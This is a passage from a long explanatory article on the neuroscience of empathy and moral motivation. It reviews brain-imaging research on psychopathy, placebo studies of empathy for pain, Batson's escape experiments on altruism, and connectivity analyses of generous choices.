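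Young's account suggests that the stranger may have been too abstract to motivate the patients. Patients who respond weakly to what they must imagine would feel little at the thought of an unseen person receiving a few pounds. If so, they should work harder when they can watch the person receive the money.

The damage may also have weakened the patients' response to small incentives of any kind. Everyone in the experiment valued the stranger's credits less than their own, and the force patients exerted for the stranger fell furthest short when the work was hard and the reward small. Researchers could test this by reducing participants' own rewards until healthy people worked equally hard for themselves and for the stranger. If vmPFC patients then worked less than healthy people for themselves as well, their reduced helping would be poor evidence that they had lost concern for others.

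## Brain imaging of psychopathy

The vmPFC patients who worked less for a stranger had brain injuries visible on a scan. Most people with psychopathy have no such injury, but they are callous, deceitful and impulsive, and many commit crimes. Their resemblance to patients with vmPFC damage gave "acquired sociopathy" its name and led researchers to look for subtler abnormalities in the same regions. After more than twenty years of brain scanning, researchers still disagree about whether there is a consistent abnormality.

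### How researchers measure psychopathy

Most studies of prisoners use psychologist Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R). As Shane and Groat (2018) explain in *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, an interviewer asks about a person's schooling, family, work and crimes, then scores 20 items, such as superficial charm, lack of empathy and poor control of behavior, as 0, 1 or 2. Researchers usually count a total of 30 or more out of 40 as psychopathy. According to the University of Groningen's *People with psychopathy can empathize with others* (2013), about 1 percent of people and 10 percent of male prisoners have the condition.

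Researchers often divide the traits into two groups. Interpersonal and affective traits include deceit, grandiosity, shallow emotion and lack of empathy. Lifestyle and antisocial traits include impulsiveness, irresponsibility and varied criminal behavior. The checklist does not require any particular trait, and more than 14 million combinations of item scores add up to 30 or more. Only four items concern callousness, shallow emotion, lack of remorse and refusal to accept responsibility. Someone could score 0 on all four and still get 32 points from the other 16 items. Few people are likely to have that profile, but two people with the same diagnosis can have very different traits.

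The checklist also counts past crimes, so it is partly circular to explain a man's crimes by saying that he is a psychopath.

Studies of the general public mostly use self-report questionnaires. These differ in how they define psychopathy, and deceitful people may not answer them honestly.

### Do psychopaths understand moral rules?

Philosophers have debated whether psychopaths, like Elliot, make moral judgments without being motivated by them. Much of the evidence comes from a test that the psychologist Elliot Turiel developed for children. Most young children say that hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that talking in class would then be fine. They seem to distinguish moral rules from conventions, which depend on someone's authority.

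In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave a version of this test to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders. The psychopaths treated conventions like moral rules, saying that breaking one would be wrong even with permission. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules like conventions. He suggested that they wanted to show they had learned the rules. They also mentioned harm to victims less often than the other offenders did when they explained why an act was wrong.

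If the psychopaths were trying to look reformed, their answers are poor evidence of what they understood. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore asked 109 offenders to sort acts into those that are morally wrong and those that only break a convention, so that calling everything morally wrong would not help. Offenders' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts, although IQ and some narrower groups of psychopathic traits did. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

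The philosopher Victor Kumar argued in 2016 that both sides of the philosophical debate had assumed their own definition of moral judgment. He proposed treating moral judgment as a natural kind, which scientists can investigate without first deciding whether it must motivate. He thought psychopaths' capacity for moral judgment was impaired but not absent. They are therefore not clear counterexamples to internalism, though Kumar thought internalism could not explain their impairment either. His conclusion depends on the impairment being real, which the 2012 result makes less certain. A 2013 review by Jana Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong also found no basis for describing psychopaths as severely morally incapacitated.

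As with Elliot's high score for moral reasoning, passing the test does not show that a person cares about morality.

### Theories of the psychopathic brain

Blair traced psychopathy mainly to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe that helps people learn which things to avoid. Most children find another person's fear or sadness unpleasant, so they learn to avoid acts that cause it. A child whose amygdala responds weakly to others' distress might not learn this. Blair also proposed that a poorly functioning vmPFC makes it hard to judge the value of outcomes and to change course when an action stops bringing rewards. The resulting frustration could lead to aggression.

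Kiehl's "paralimbic hypothesis" concerns a wider brain system that includes the amygdala, the vmPFC and the ACC. Problems across this system might explain why psychopaths make impulsive decisions, respond little to other people's feelings and fail to notice their own errors.

Both theories drew support from experiments in which psychopathic people performed much like patients with vmPFC damage, including on tests of moral and economic decisions. But similar performance can have different causes, and patients with damage to the vmPFC or ACC rarely have the full set of psychopathic traits.

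### A review of 1,573 tests

*Psychopathy and medial frontal cortex* (Deming, Griffiths and colleagues, 2024) tested these theories against published brain scans of adults. It reviewed 77 studies of brain activity during tasks and 24 studies of gray matter, the tissue that contains most of the brain's nerve cell bodies. The review covered the vmPFC, the ACC and the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex (dmPFC), which lies above the vmPFC on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

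The 101 studies contained 1,573 tests of whether psychopathy was related to one of these regions, and 85.4 percent found no significant relationship. The table adds up the results for total psychopathy scores and for both groups of traits. "Less" means that people with more psychopathic traits had less activity or gray matter.

| Measure | Less | No significant relationship | More |
|---|---|---|---|
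| vmPFC activity | 34 | 406 | 15 |
| ACC activity | 45 | 361 | 28 |
| dmPFC activity | 34 | 368 | 31 |
| vmPFC gray matter | 17 | 74 | 7 |
| ACC gray matter | 6 | 78 | 5 |
| dmPFC gray matter | 7 | 57 | 0 |

Significant results for the vmPFC more often show reduced activity than increased activity, as the theories predict. But many of the tests are not independent. One study of 70 people looking at facial expressions supplied 10 of the 34 findings of reduced vmPFC activity.

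The locations of the significant results also varied widely. Studies usually report a peak, the point where an effect is strongest. Deming and his colleagues drew a small sphere around each of 113 peaks related to total psychopathy scores and checked whether at least half of it lay within the region the original researchers had named. Only 47 did, and the others lay mostly in neighboring areas or in white matter, which connects brain regions. An effect can extend well beyond its peak, so some of these results may still have involved the named region.

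Empathy tasks, in which people had to work out what someone else was feeling from more than a facial expression, produced significant results more often. About 38 percent of the relevant studies linked higher total psychopathy scores to less vmPFC activity. For the ACC, 44 percent found less activity and 44 percent found more, with some studies reporting both. But only ten studies used these tasks, and three of those with significant results came from one research group and probably shared participants.

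Larger studies also found significant relationships more often, but in conflicting directions. In the largest third of the ACC studies, 40 percent linked higher total scores to less activity and 35 percent to more. For gray matter in the vmPFC, the larger studies supported the theories less. About 32 percent of all the studies found less gray matter in people with higher total scores, but only 12.5 percent of the largest ones did.

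### Why null results do not prove there is no effect

Like the coin-prediction experiment, most of these studies were small enough to miss a weak effect. If a study of 63 people finds a correlation of zero between psychopathy and brain activity, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.25.

The table compares how often Deming and his colleagues found null results with how often they should occur if the true correlation between psychopathy and vmPFC activity were −0.1. Psychopathy would then account for 1 percent of the variation in that activity between people. The expected rate assumes a study of average size and a simple test with the usual 5 percent threshold.

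| Studies of vmPFC activity | Average number of participants | Null results found | Null results expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | 22 | 93.6% | 93% |
| All | 63 | 89.2% | 88% |
| Largest third | 123 | 81.7% | 80% |

So a weak but real effect could produce about as many null results as the researchers found. If there were no effect, about 95 percent of the tests should be null, regardless of sample size. Whole-brain analyses use stricter thresholds than this calculation assumes, so they could miss somewhat larger effects too.

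The direction of the significant results is harder to explain. If the true correlation were −0.1, a study of 63 people would be nearly 40 times as likely to find a significant decrease in activity as a significant increase. But 34 of the significant results were decreases and 15 were increases, so a single weak effect does not fit the evidence well. The relationship may differ between tasks or between groups of people, or many of the significant results may be false positives.

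Deming and colleagues note that detecting links between personality and brain measurements may take hundreds or thousands of participants. Even the largest studies they reviewed, which had 57 to 311 participants for vmPFC activity, were probably too small. The review is strong evidence against a large, consistent abnormality in these regions, but much weaker evidence against a small one.

### Conflicting meta-analyses

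Two earlier meta-analyses of brain-activity studies had each found more agreement among the studies. In 2018 Timm Poeppl and colleagues concluded that psychopathy was associated with abnormally low activity in the dmPFC, and suggested that this might contribute to a lack of empathy and remorse. But in 2020 Deming and Michael Koenigs concluded that it was associated with abnormally high activity in the same part of the dmPFC. Their result fitted a proposal that psychopaths fail to quiet the default mode network when they need to concentrate on a task.

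Each explanation is plausible by itself, but they start from opposite findings. The dmPFC takes part in many kinds of social thinking, so researchers can find a psychological explanation for either result. Deming and Koenigs also found reduced activity in the upper part of the ACC. However, they included only studies that analyzed the whole brain, while the 2024 review also included studies of regions chosen in advance.

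### How null results disappeared from reviews

Null results were already common in the original studies when many reviewers were describing psychopathy as a brain disorder. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (2021), Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues compared 38 original studies of brain structure with 45 reviews of the field. They counted each reported effect as positive or null:

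| | Original studies | Reviews |
|---|---|---|
| All effects | 791 | 1,001 |
| Share that were null | 64.1% | 9.0% |
| Effects in the amygdala | 13 | 116 |
| Share that were null | 46.2% | 2.6% |

The reviews reported far more amygdala effects than the original studies did because different reviewers cited the same findings. Reviewers also left out nearly all of the null results for the amygdala, even though it is central to the leading theories. Leaving out null results might have been reasonable for regions that no theory mentions. Reviewers who searched the literature systematically did no better than those who chose studies less formally.

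The exact share of null results depends on what researchers count as null. Jalava and his colleagues counted a result as null if a paper named a region in its introduction but then reported nothing about it. A 2022 count put the null share for amygdala structure at about 70 percent, not 46. But no reasonable way of counting would bring the share in the original studies close to 9 percent.

The omissions had practical consequences, because lawyers and clinicians tend to rely on reviews. Fifteen of the 45 reviews made recommendations for the justice system, such as treating psychopaths as less responsible for their crimes, and all 15 took the evidence to show that psychopathy has a biological basis in the brain. Lawyers first presented brain scans of a psychopath in an American court in 2009, in the murder case of Brian Dugan.

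The philosopher Rasmus Larsen, who worked on both reviews, draws the most skeptical conclusion. He argues in *The Neuroscience of Psychopathy Has a Spin Problem*, an excerpt from his book *Psychopathy Unmasked*, that no reliable evidence links PCL-R psychopathy to any brain abnormality. He thinks drug use, medication or head injuries might better explain the scattered positive findings. He suspects that scientists have made their results look stronger than they are, though he accepts that some reviewers may simply have overlooked null results.

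### The remaining case for a neural account

Larsen goes further than the 2024 review, which found that the evidence does not support a consistent role for the medial frontal cortex. Larsen co-wrote that review and the 2021 one, so the three works are not independent assessments.

Researchers who defend a neural account can cite individual positive studies. Nummenmaa et al. (2021) scanned 19 violent offenders with psychopathy, 19 matched controls and 100 other people with no criminal convictions. The offenders had less dense gray matter in the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes and overlaps with the vmPFC. Deming and colleagues report that psychopathy was also associated with more vmPFC activity while participants watched violent film clips. The structural result fits the older theories well, but the increased activity is harder to reconcile with the idea that the vmPFC is simply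 underactive.

Opposite effects may also cancel out in the total score, hiding real relationships. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes an experiment in which people imagined others in pain. Those with more interpersonal and affective traits had less activity in the anterior insula and two other regions, while antisocial lifestyle traits were related to greater activity. But the 2024 review also looked at each group of traits separately and found mostly null results there too.

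Deming and his colleagues think that future studies should focus on how large brain networks interact. Several studies have linked psychopathy to unusual interactions between the default mode network and the salience network, which helps people notice what is important. The proposal is reasonable, but no one has yet done the same kind of count of the evidence for it. Deming and his colleagues also say that researchers should take seriously the possibility that psychopathy has no consistent pattern in the brain.

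### Lacking empathy and not using it

Most of these studies measured people's spontaneous responses. If a psychopath's brain responds weakly to someone else's pain, he may be unable to empathize, or he may be able to but seldom do it.

Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues tested this in 2013 with psychopathic offenders in the Netherlands. The experiment had three parts:

1. Participants watched films of two hands touching in a loving, rejecting, painful or neutral way, with no special instructions.
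2. They watched the films again and tried to empathize. As Live Science's *Coldhearted Psychopaths Feel Empathy Too* reports, the researchers told them to "feel with the receiving or the approaching hand".
3. A researcher touched or hit the participants' own hands in similar ways, to find the brain regions that responded to the real experience.

During the first viewing, the offenders had less activity than healthy people in brain regions involved in movement, touch and emotion, including the insula. When they tried to empathize, the difference nearly disappeared. Keysers told Live Science that psychopaths seem to have "a switch" for their empathy. The University of Groningen said more cautiously that empathy appeared to be less automatic in psychopaths, and that the finding needed more research before therapists could use it.

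The experiment is good evidence that a weak spontaneous response does not prove an inability to respond, but weaker evidence that the offenders empathized normally when asked. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* calls the latter interpretation "somewhat speculative" because it rests entirely on brain activity. The instruction may only have made the offenders pay closer attention to the hands. They also always received it on the second viewing, when they already knew the films. The lack of a clear difference between the groups is another null result from a small study.

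Shane and Groat tried to rule out the possibility that participants were only working out what another person felt. They studied 67 people on probation or parole, 15 of whom scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. Participants viewed unpleasant and neutral pictures, and before each one the researchers told them to watch naturally, or to increase or decrease whatever emotion they felt. When they watched naturally, the high scorers had less activity than the others in most of the regions that the researchers associated with emotion. When participants tried to feel more, activity rose in the left insula, the orbitofrontal cortex and the ACC in all groups, and their ratings of their own emotions matched this increase.

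Those ratings are useful because they do not require inferring what people felt from the scans. But people who have just been told to feel more may report feeling more to cooperate. The experiment also tested unpleasant emotion in general, so someone could have succeeded by feeling disgust at an injury without any concern for the injured person.

A larger experiment suggests the opposite. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 male prisoners, 37 of whom scored 30 or more. When the high scorers imagined themselves in pain, regions that often respond to pain and empathy were active, including the anterior insula and the amygdala. When they imagined someone else in pain, these regions did not respond in the same way, but activity in the ventral striatum increased.

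The ventral striatum often responds to rewards, but concluding from its activity that the psychopaths enjoyed the thought of another person's suffering would be a reverse inference. The result does suggest that asking psychopaths to imagine another person's pain is not always enough. Meffert's instruction to feel with a hand may have been easier to follow, or the results may differ because Decety compared prisoners with other prisoners and Meffert compared offenders with healthy people.

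In *Dissociating the ability and propensity for empathy* (2014), Keysers and Valeria Gazzola suggest that people's tendency to empathize may predict helping that requires sacrifice better than their ability to empathize does. This is plausible because, outside experiments, people are rarely told to empathize with someone who needs help. An offender who empathizes on request may also do so only to please the researcher or to look reformed.

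### One diagnosis and many motives

People with the same diagnosis can act badly for different reasons. Suppose two men both score 32 on the PCL-R, and each injures a shop assistant. One did it during a robbery he had planned, and gave no thought to the assistant's fear. The other lost his temper in an argument and regretted it an hour later. A researcher who compares "psychopaths" with "controls" puts both men in one group and looks for an abnormality they share. If she finds an average difference between the groups, it may describe only one of the men. If she finds none, the two men may differ from the controls in opposite directions, so that their differences cancel out.

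Studies of narrower traits give some reason to take this seriously. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that, in dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save others, interpersonal and antisocial psychopathic traits were related to accepting the sacrifice, while affective traits, which include callousness, were related to rejecting it. These relationships appeared only when participants received additional feedback about emotions. The result for affective traits is the opposite of what we would expect if psychopaths resembled vmPFC patients, who accept such sacrifices more often than other people.

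## Shared pain and the motive to help

Researchers who study empathy in psychopathy often treat activity in the anterior insula and the ACC as a sign that someone shares another person's pain. The neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues did much to establish this practice with *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). In some trials, a woman in the scanner received a painful shock, and in others she saw a signal that her partner, in the same room, was receiving one.

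The anterior insula on both sides and part of the ACC were active in both cases, and more active in women with higher empathy scores. Other regions responded only to the woman's own pain, including the somatosensory cortex, which registers where and how strongly something affects the body. Singer and her colleagues concluded that empathy involves the brain activity that makes pain unpleasant, but not the activity that registers its sensory qualities.

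The scans directly support only the claim that a woman's own pain and her partner's pain activate overlapping brain regions. They do not directly support the stronger claim that her brain represents both in the same way, so that she feels something like his pain when she sees the signal, or the further claim that she is concerned for him and wants his pain to stop for his sake.

### Empathy, distress and concern

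In this research, empathy usually means sharing another person's feeling, at least in part. Personal distress is the discomfort a person feels when witnessing someone else's suffering. Empathic concern is closer to what most people call sympathy or compassion. Daniel Batson defines it in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009) as "other-oriented emotion felt for someone in need".

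Feeling what another person feels and wanting to help them can occur separately. A father can comfort a child who is afraid of the dark without feeling any fear himself, and a viewer who winces at a famine appeal may change the channel. Sharing someone's pain can also give a person a selfish reason to help, because she may want her own discomfort to end.

Batson's empathy-altruism hypothesis is that feeling concern for another person produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to benefit that person (Batson and Shaw, 1991, *Evidence for Altruism*). The hypothesis could be true even if people never shared one another's pain.

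### Separate patterns for felt and observed pain

Each voxel in a brain scan covers thousands of neurons, so different neurons in the same place can look like a single shared response. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) also does not necessarily indicate pain, as Yarkoni argued.

In *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns*, Krishnan, Woo and colleagues (2016) therefore looked for patterns of brain activity that tracked how much pain people reported. They applied painful heat at three temperatures to the forearms and feet of 28 people. The participants also looked at pictures of injured hands and feet and imagined having the injuries themselves.

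For felt pain, the researchers used a pattern from earlier work that responds to painful heat but not to social rejection or unpleasant emotion in general. For observed pain, they trained a new pattern and tested it each time on a person whose scans they had left out of training. The table shows the share of participants in whom each pattern responded more strongly to the highest level of pain than to the lowest, which would be 50 percent by chance.

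| Pattern | Felt pain | Observed pain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on felt pain | 100% | 32% (not significant) |
| Trained on observed pain | 64% (not significant) | 100% |

The patterns also differed within the parts of the insula and ACC that both kinds of pain activated. The pattern for observed pain relied largely on regions that people use to think about other people's minds, such as the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and the temporoparietal junction. Krishnan and her colleagues concluded that the overlap in earlier studies did not reflect a shared experience of pain.

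These results are strong evidence against the idea that people feel a copy of someone else's pain, but the two kinds of pain may still overlap somewhat. With 28 participants, a score of 64 percent is compatible with a modest real effect. The researchers also acknowledge that training one pattern on both kinds of pain would have been a more sensitive way to detect overlap.

The instructions make the result harder to interpret. The researchers asked people to imagine the injuries as their own so that the two kinds of pain would be as likely as possible to overlap. But someone who follows that instruction may not be thinking about another person.

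### Changing empathy with a fake painkiller

In *Placebo analgesia and its opioidergic regulation*, Rütgen, Seidel and colleagues (2015) tested whether reducing people's own pain would also reduce their empathy. They gave some participants an inert pill, which a doctor described as an expensive and highly effective painkiller. The researchers then secretly gave these participants weaker shocks to strengthen their belief in the pill. A control group took no pill.

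In the scanner, the 102 participants either received shocks or saw signals that a woman sitting nearby was receiving them. She was working with the researchers and did not actually receive any shocks. Participants knew she had not taken the pill.

In a second experiment, 50 other people took the fake painkiller, and half of them also took naltrexone, which blocks the body's natural opioids. If the fake painkiller works by releasing these opioids, naltrexone should cancel its effect. The table gives the differences between groups in standard deviations.

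| Response | Reduction with the fake painkiller | Increase with naltrexone |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of own pain | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Rating of the other person's pain | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Unpleasantness of watching | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Brain activity during own pain | 0.46 | Not measured |
| Brain activity during the other's pain | 0.40 | Not measured |

The brain activity is an average across the anterior insula and the middle of the cingulate cortex. The researchers changed people's own pain and observed a change in their empathy, so the experiments provide evidence of a causal connection, which Singer's and Krishnan's scans could not.

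### Why the two results differ

Both sets of results could be correct, because two responses can have different patterns and still depend on a common factor. The dispute is about what that factor is. Krishnan and her colleagues attribute the overlapping activity to general processes such as attention, arousal and negative emotion. A pill that dampened these processes could make people respond less to both their own pain and someone else's, even if the brain represented the two differently.

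Rütgen and his colleagues answer that they subtracted responses to harmless shocks, which should remove the pill's general effects. They also point out that pattern analysis is still correlational and limited by the scanner's resolution. But if the pill changes unpleasant emotion only when a shock hurts, the subtraction would not remove that effect. *Beyond Sharing Unpleasant Affect* (Rütgen, Wirth and colleagues, 2021) reports that a fake painkiller also changed how people experienced unpleasant touch, so its effects are not confined to pain.

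The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Rütgen and his colleagues claim only that pain and empathy for pain are partly equivalent, in their unpleasantness. This fits Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021), *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, which found that relieving pain in one part of the body did not specifically reduce empathy for pain in that part.

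The pill may also have worked through people's beliefs. A participant who feels only a mild shock may assume it is mild for the other person too, and so feel less sorry for her. That would explain the lower empathy without any shared representation of pain.

In *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain*, Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm (2026) tried to remove such expectations by describing both naltrexone and an inert pill as contrast agents for the scanner. Each of the 35 participants took naltrexone in one session and the inert pill in another. The researchers predicted that naltrexone would increase pain and empathy, but on naltrexone, participants rated their own shocks as less painful and found it less unpleasant to watch someone else receive shocks. Their ratings of the other person's pain did not change significantly.

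The two responses changed together, which is some support for a shared mechanism, but both changed in the direction opposite to the prediction. Naltrexone also had no significant effect on how people tolerated cold water, and a technical fault made the brain scans unusable. Braunstein and her colleagues note that the fake-painkiller studies all come from their laboratory and still need independent replication.

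### From sharing pain to helping

If sharing pain leads people to help, dulling that shared pain should make them help less. Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues tested this in *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (2022), with 90 people and a grip task like the one Lockwood's team used with vmPFC patients. If a participant rested, another person would supposedly receive six shocks. The participant could spare that person one to five of the shocks by squeezing hard enough.

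People who had taken a fake painkiller squeezed less hard when they helped, and they chose to help less often at the lowest level of help. The pill didn't significantly reduce empathy this time, but a statistical analysis attributed its effect on people's choices to how unpleasant they found the other person's pain. These findings are hard to reconcile, because the pill could only work through that feeling by changing it.

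Participants also felt the unpleasantness themselves, so they may have squeezed to spare the other person pain or to spare themselves the discomfort of knowing about it. The experiment can't separate these motives because participants couldn't avoid the discomfort by leaving.

### Batson's escape experiments

Batson had found a way to separate them four decades earlier. In an experiment he and his colleagues published in 1981, 44 women each watched a student called Elaine over what seemed to be closed-circuit television. Elaine, who was working with the researchers, appeared to suffer badly from a series of electric shocks. The experimenter then asked each participant whether she would take Elaine's place.

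The researchers varied whether participants who refused could leave or had to keep watching. They also gave some participants questionnaire answers suggesting that Elaine shared their values and interests, which was meant to increase their concern for her. The others read that she was very different from them.

The experiment relied on this reasoning:

1. A woman who acts from distress wants her own discomfort to end. She can end it by taking Elaine's place or by getting away from the sight of Elaine's suffering.
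2. If she can leave, she has a cheaper way to end her discomfort than taking the shocks. She should therefore help less often when escape is easy.
3. A woman who acts from concern wants Elaine's suffering to end. Leaving does nothing for Elaine, so an easy escape should not make her less likely to help.

These were the shares of women who offered to take Elaine's place:

| Elaine seemed | Escape was easy | Escape was difficult |
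|---|---|---|
| Different from the participant | 18% | 64% |
| Similar to the participant | 91% | 82% |

When Elaine seemed different, most women helped only if they would otherwise have to keep watching. When she seemed similar, nearly all of them helped even though they could leave. If these women had wanted only to stop their own discomfort, they could have left instead of taking shocks.

Each percentage comes from just 11 women, but later experiments support the pattern. According to In-Mind's *Altruism*, researchers have used this design more than half a dozen times, and people with little concern consistently help less when escape is easy.

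Open Textbooks for Hong Kong also describes a 1983 study in which Batson's team compared people who reported mainly distress with people who reported mainly concern. The distressed participants were more likely to help than the concerned ones when they would otherwise have to watch all the shocks. This makes it less likely that the concerned participants were simply more helpful people. In another study that year, Batson's team made helping especially painful, and even people who felt mainly concern seemed to put themselves first.

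### Egoistic explanations

A defender of egoism can deny that leaving the room is an escape. A woman who feels for Elaine may expect to keep thinking about her after leaving, and may take the shocks to spare herself those thoughts. Leaving would not achieve that selfish goal, so she would help whether or not she could leave.

A person may also help because she expects to feel guilty if she doesn't. In 1988 Batson and his colleagues tested this by giving some people a good excuse not to help, such as telling them that most others had refused. People with strong concern still tended to help. This counts against fear of disapproval as their main motive, but it doesn't rule out guilt, because someone can feel guilty even with a good excuse.

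Another egoistic explanation is that concerned people want the satisfaction of having helped. If so, they should be disappointed when the problem is solved without them. Batson's team found that people with strong concern were about as pleased when the other person's need was relieved in some other way as when they relieved it themselves. They may still have wanted the pleasure of knowing the person was all right.

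The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued that people may help those they feel close to because they see those others as partly themselves. The first Elaine experiment is open to this explanation because it used similarity to increase concern. Evidence that people share pain wouldn't answer his argument, because if a helper experiences someone else's pain as her own, relieving it is more like helping herself.

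### Brain responses and costly help among soccer fans

*Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences in costly helping* (Hein, Silani and colleagues, 2010) combined brain scans with a choice about whether to suffer for someone else. The team included Batson and Singer. According to Big Think, the participants were 16 men from a Zurich soccer fan club.

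Each man saw a fan of his own soccer team and a fan of a rival team receive painful shocks. He could then take half of the other man's shocks himself, watch a soccer video, or watch the other man suffer. On average, the men helped fans of their own team more often than rivals.

When a man saw a fellow fan in pain, activity in his anterior insula and the concern he reported best predicted whether he would help. When he saw a rival fan in pain, activity in his nucleus accumbens and a low opinion of the rival best predicted a refusal to help. Hein and her colleagues concluded that insula activity related to empathy can motivate people to help even when helping requires a sacrifice.

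The video gave participants an easy way to avoid watching, so distress is a less likely explanation for their help. But the researchers did not compare this with a condition in which escape was difficult, so they could not tell whether ease of escape affected helping. A fan might also take shocks for another fan out of loyalty. The brain data do not rule this out, because loyalty could also make the insula respond more strongly to a fellow fan's pain.

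The small sample is another limitation. With 16 people, a correlation must be about 0.5 or higher to be statistically significant, so significant correlations in a study this small are likely to be exaggerated. Hein and other colleagues later tried to identify people's motives directly from brain activity.

### Brain markers of care and distress

*The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* describes the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, as typically associated with pleasure and with schadenfreude, or enjoyment of another's misfortune. But as with the psychopathic prisoners, activity there does not show that the soccer fans enjoyed what they saw. Ashar, Andrews-Hanna and colleagues (2017) found in *Empathic Care and Distress* that activity in the nucleus accumbens went with feelings of care, so the same activity could accompany either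 care or schadenfreude.

Ashar and his colleagues scanned people as they listened to true stories of suffering, and developed separate brain markers for care and distress. Care was more closely related to the nucleus accumbens and the medial orbitofrontal cortex, and distress to regions involved in movement and bodily sensation. This suggests that a bodily response to someone else's pain may be a better sign of distress than of care.

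People with strong bodily responses to others' pain may give more. In *Neural mechanisms of costly helping in the general population and mirror-pain synesthetes*, Ioumpa, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied people who say they physically feel pain when they see it in others. Their donations to reduce another person's pain rose more steeply with its intensity than other participants' donations did. But they also had more discomfort of their own to relieve, so this result doesn't show whether they gave to help the other person or to feel better themselves.

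Other studies link costly help more closely to concern. *Empathic concern drives costly altruism* (FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues, 2015) reported that people with a general tendency to feel concern were more altruistic, but found no such relationship for a tendency to feel distress. The regions involved included the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, where damage was also associated with less help for a stranger among Lockwood's patients. The study measured people's existing traits and did not change their concern, so it does not establish the causal claim in its title.

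*Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress in costly altruism* compared people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with other people as they waited for pain and as they watched a stranger wait for it. The donors' brain patterns in the anterior insula were more alike across the two situations than other people's. Shared representations may therefore play a role in altruism outside the laboratory, at least when the shared feeling is fear. But the scans took place after the donations, and the surgery may have changed how donors responded to other people's fear.

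### What brain data can add to the escape design

Batson inferred people's motives from how their helping changed when they could stop watching someone suffer. Brain data could improve this design by letting researchers measure care and distress while people watch, without interrupting them to ask what they feel. The data could also help explain why two people in the same situation choose differently.

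A marker of care, like any decoder, would not by itself show what moved someone to help. Ashar's markers also rely on people's reports of their feelings, so they could reproduce any consistent mistakes in them. In a separate group of 200 people, the marker for distress was associated only with unpleasant feelings, while the marker for care was associated with a mixture of pleasant and unpleasant ones. A defender of egoism could therefore say that even a caring person helps in order to end the unpleasant part of what she feels.

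An experiment could measure both markers when escape is easy and when it is difficult. If care leads people to help for the other person's sake, a strong response in the care marker should predict helping even when escape is easy, while a strong response in the distress marker should predict it mainly when escape is difficult. If easy escape weakened both markers' relationships with helping equally, the result would count against Batson's hypothesis. If it weakened only the distress marker's relationship with helping, an egoist could still argue that caring people help because they expect to feel guilty if they leave, and researchers would need to vary that expectation as well.

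## Classifying the motive behind identical generous choices

Training a classifier to identify motives requires acts whose motives are known. Grit Hein, Ernst Fehr and three colleagues tried to obtain such acts by inducing the motives, in a study published in 2016 as *The brain's functional network architecture reveals human motives*. They led some people to feel empathy for a partner and others to feel that a partner had been kind to them. Both groups then made the same choices about money in a brain scanner, and the researchers tested whether a classifier could identify each person's group from the scans.

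### Creating two motives for the same choice

The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two procedures, which they called motive inductions. Each participant had two partners, both working with the researchers. In the empathy group, participants repeatedly watched one partner receive painful shocks. In the reciprocity group, one partner gave up money several times to save the participant from painful shocks. The other partner in each group did neither, so choices about this "baseline" partner showed how generous the participant was without an induction.

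Participants in both groups received the same number of painful shocks themselves, so the groups did not differ in how much pain they had been through. The analysis included 34 people, 18 in the empathy group and 16 in the reciprocity group.

In the scanner, participants repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with one of their partners. The Psychologist's *Mind wide open* (2016) gives the example of £10 for oneself and £2 for the partner, or £4 for oneself and £10 for the partner. Both groups faced the same choices.

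Each induction made people more generous than they were toward the baseline partner, and by about the same amount. In a Bayesian analysis, equal increases were about five times as likely as unequal ones. The groups also showed no detectable difference in the amount of activity in any part of the brain, even at a very lenient statistical threshold. In both groups, the left anterior insula, the left ventral striatum and the ACC were more active during generous choices toward the partner from the induction than during those toward the baseline partner. Hein and her colleagues therefore examined how these three regions influenced one another.

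### Estimating influence between brain regions

Two brain regions have functional connectivity if their activity is correlated. Effective connectivity is the influence that one region has on another. It is harder to establish, because the activity of two regions can also be correlated when something else influences both.

Dynamic causal modeling is a widely used way to estimate effective connectivity. *An MCMC-Based Method for Dynamic Causal Modeling of Effective Connectivity* (Fales, Song and Lazar, 2026) describes its two sets of equations. The first describes how neural activity in each region changes in response to other regions and to events in the experiment. The second converts this hidden activity into the slow blood-oxygen signal that a scanner records. Software then adjusts the connection strengths to fit the recorded signal.

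In simplified form, the equation for the insula might be:

change in insula activity = a × ACC activity + c × outside input − d × insula activity

Here a is the strength of the connection from the ACC, c is the effect of events in the experiment, and d makes activity die away. Activity in the ACC tends to raise activity in the insula if a is positive and lower it if a is negative.

Hein and her colleagues modeled four connections: from the ACC to the insula, from the insula to the ACC, and from each of these regions to the ventral striatum. They also modeled an outside input to each of the three regions, which made seven numbers to estimate. They estimated these numbers for each participant's generous choices toward each partner, then subtracted the baseline partner's numbers from the other partner's. The seven differences measured how the induction had changed the participant's estimated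 connectivity.

On average, the ACC positively influenced the insula in both groups. In the reciprocity group, the insula also positively influenced the ACC and the ventral striatum. In the empathy group, the insula's influence on the ventral striatum was slightly negative.

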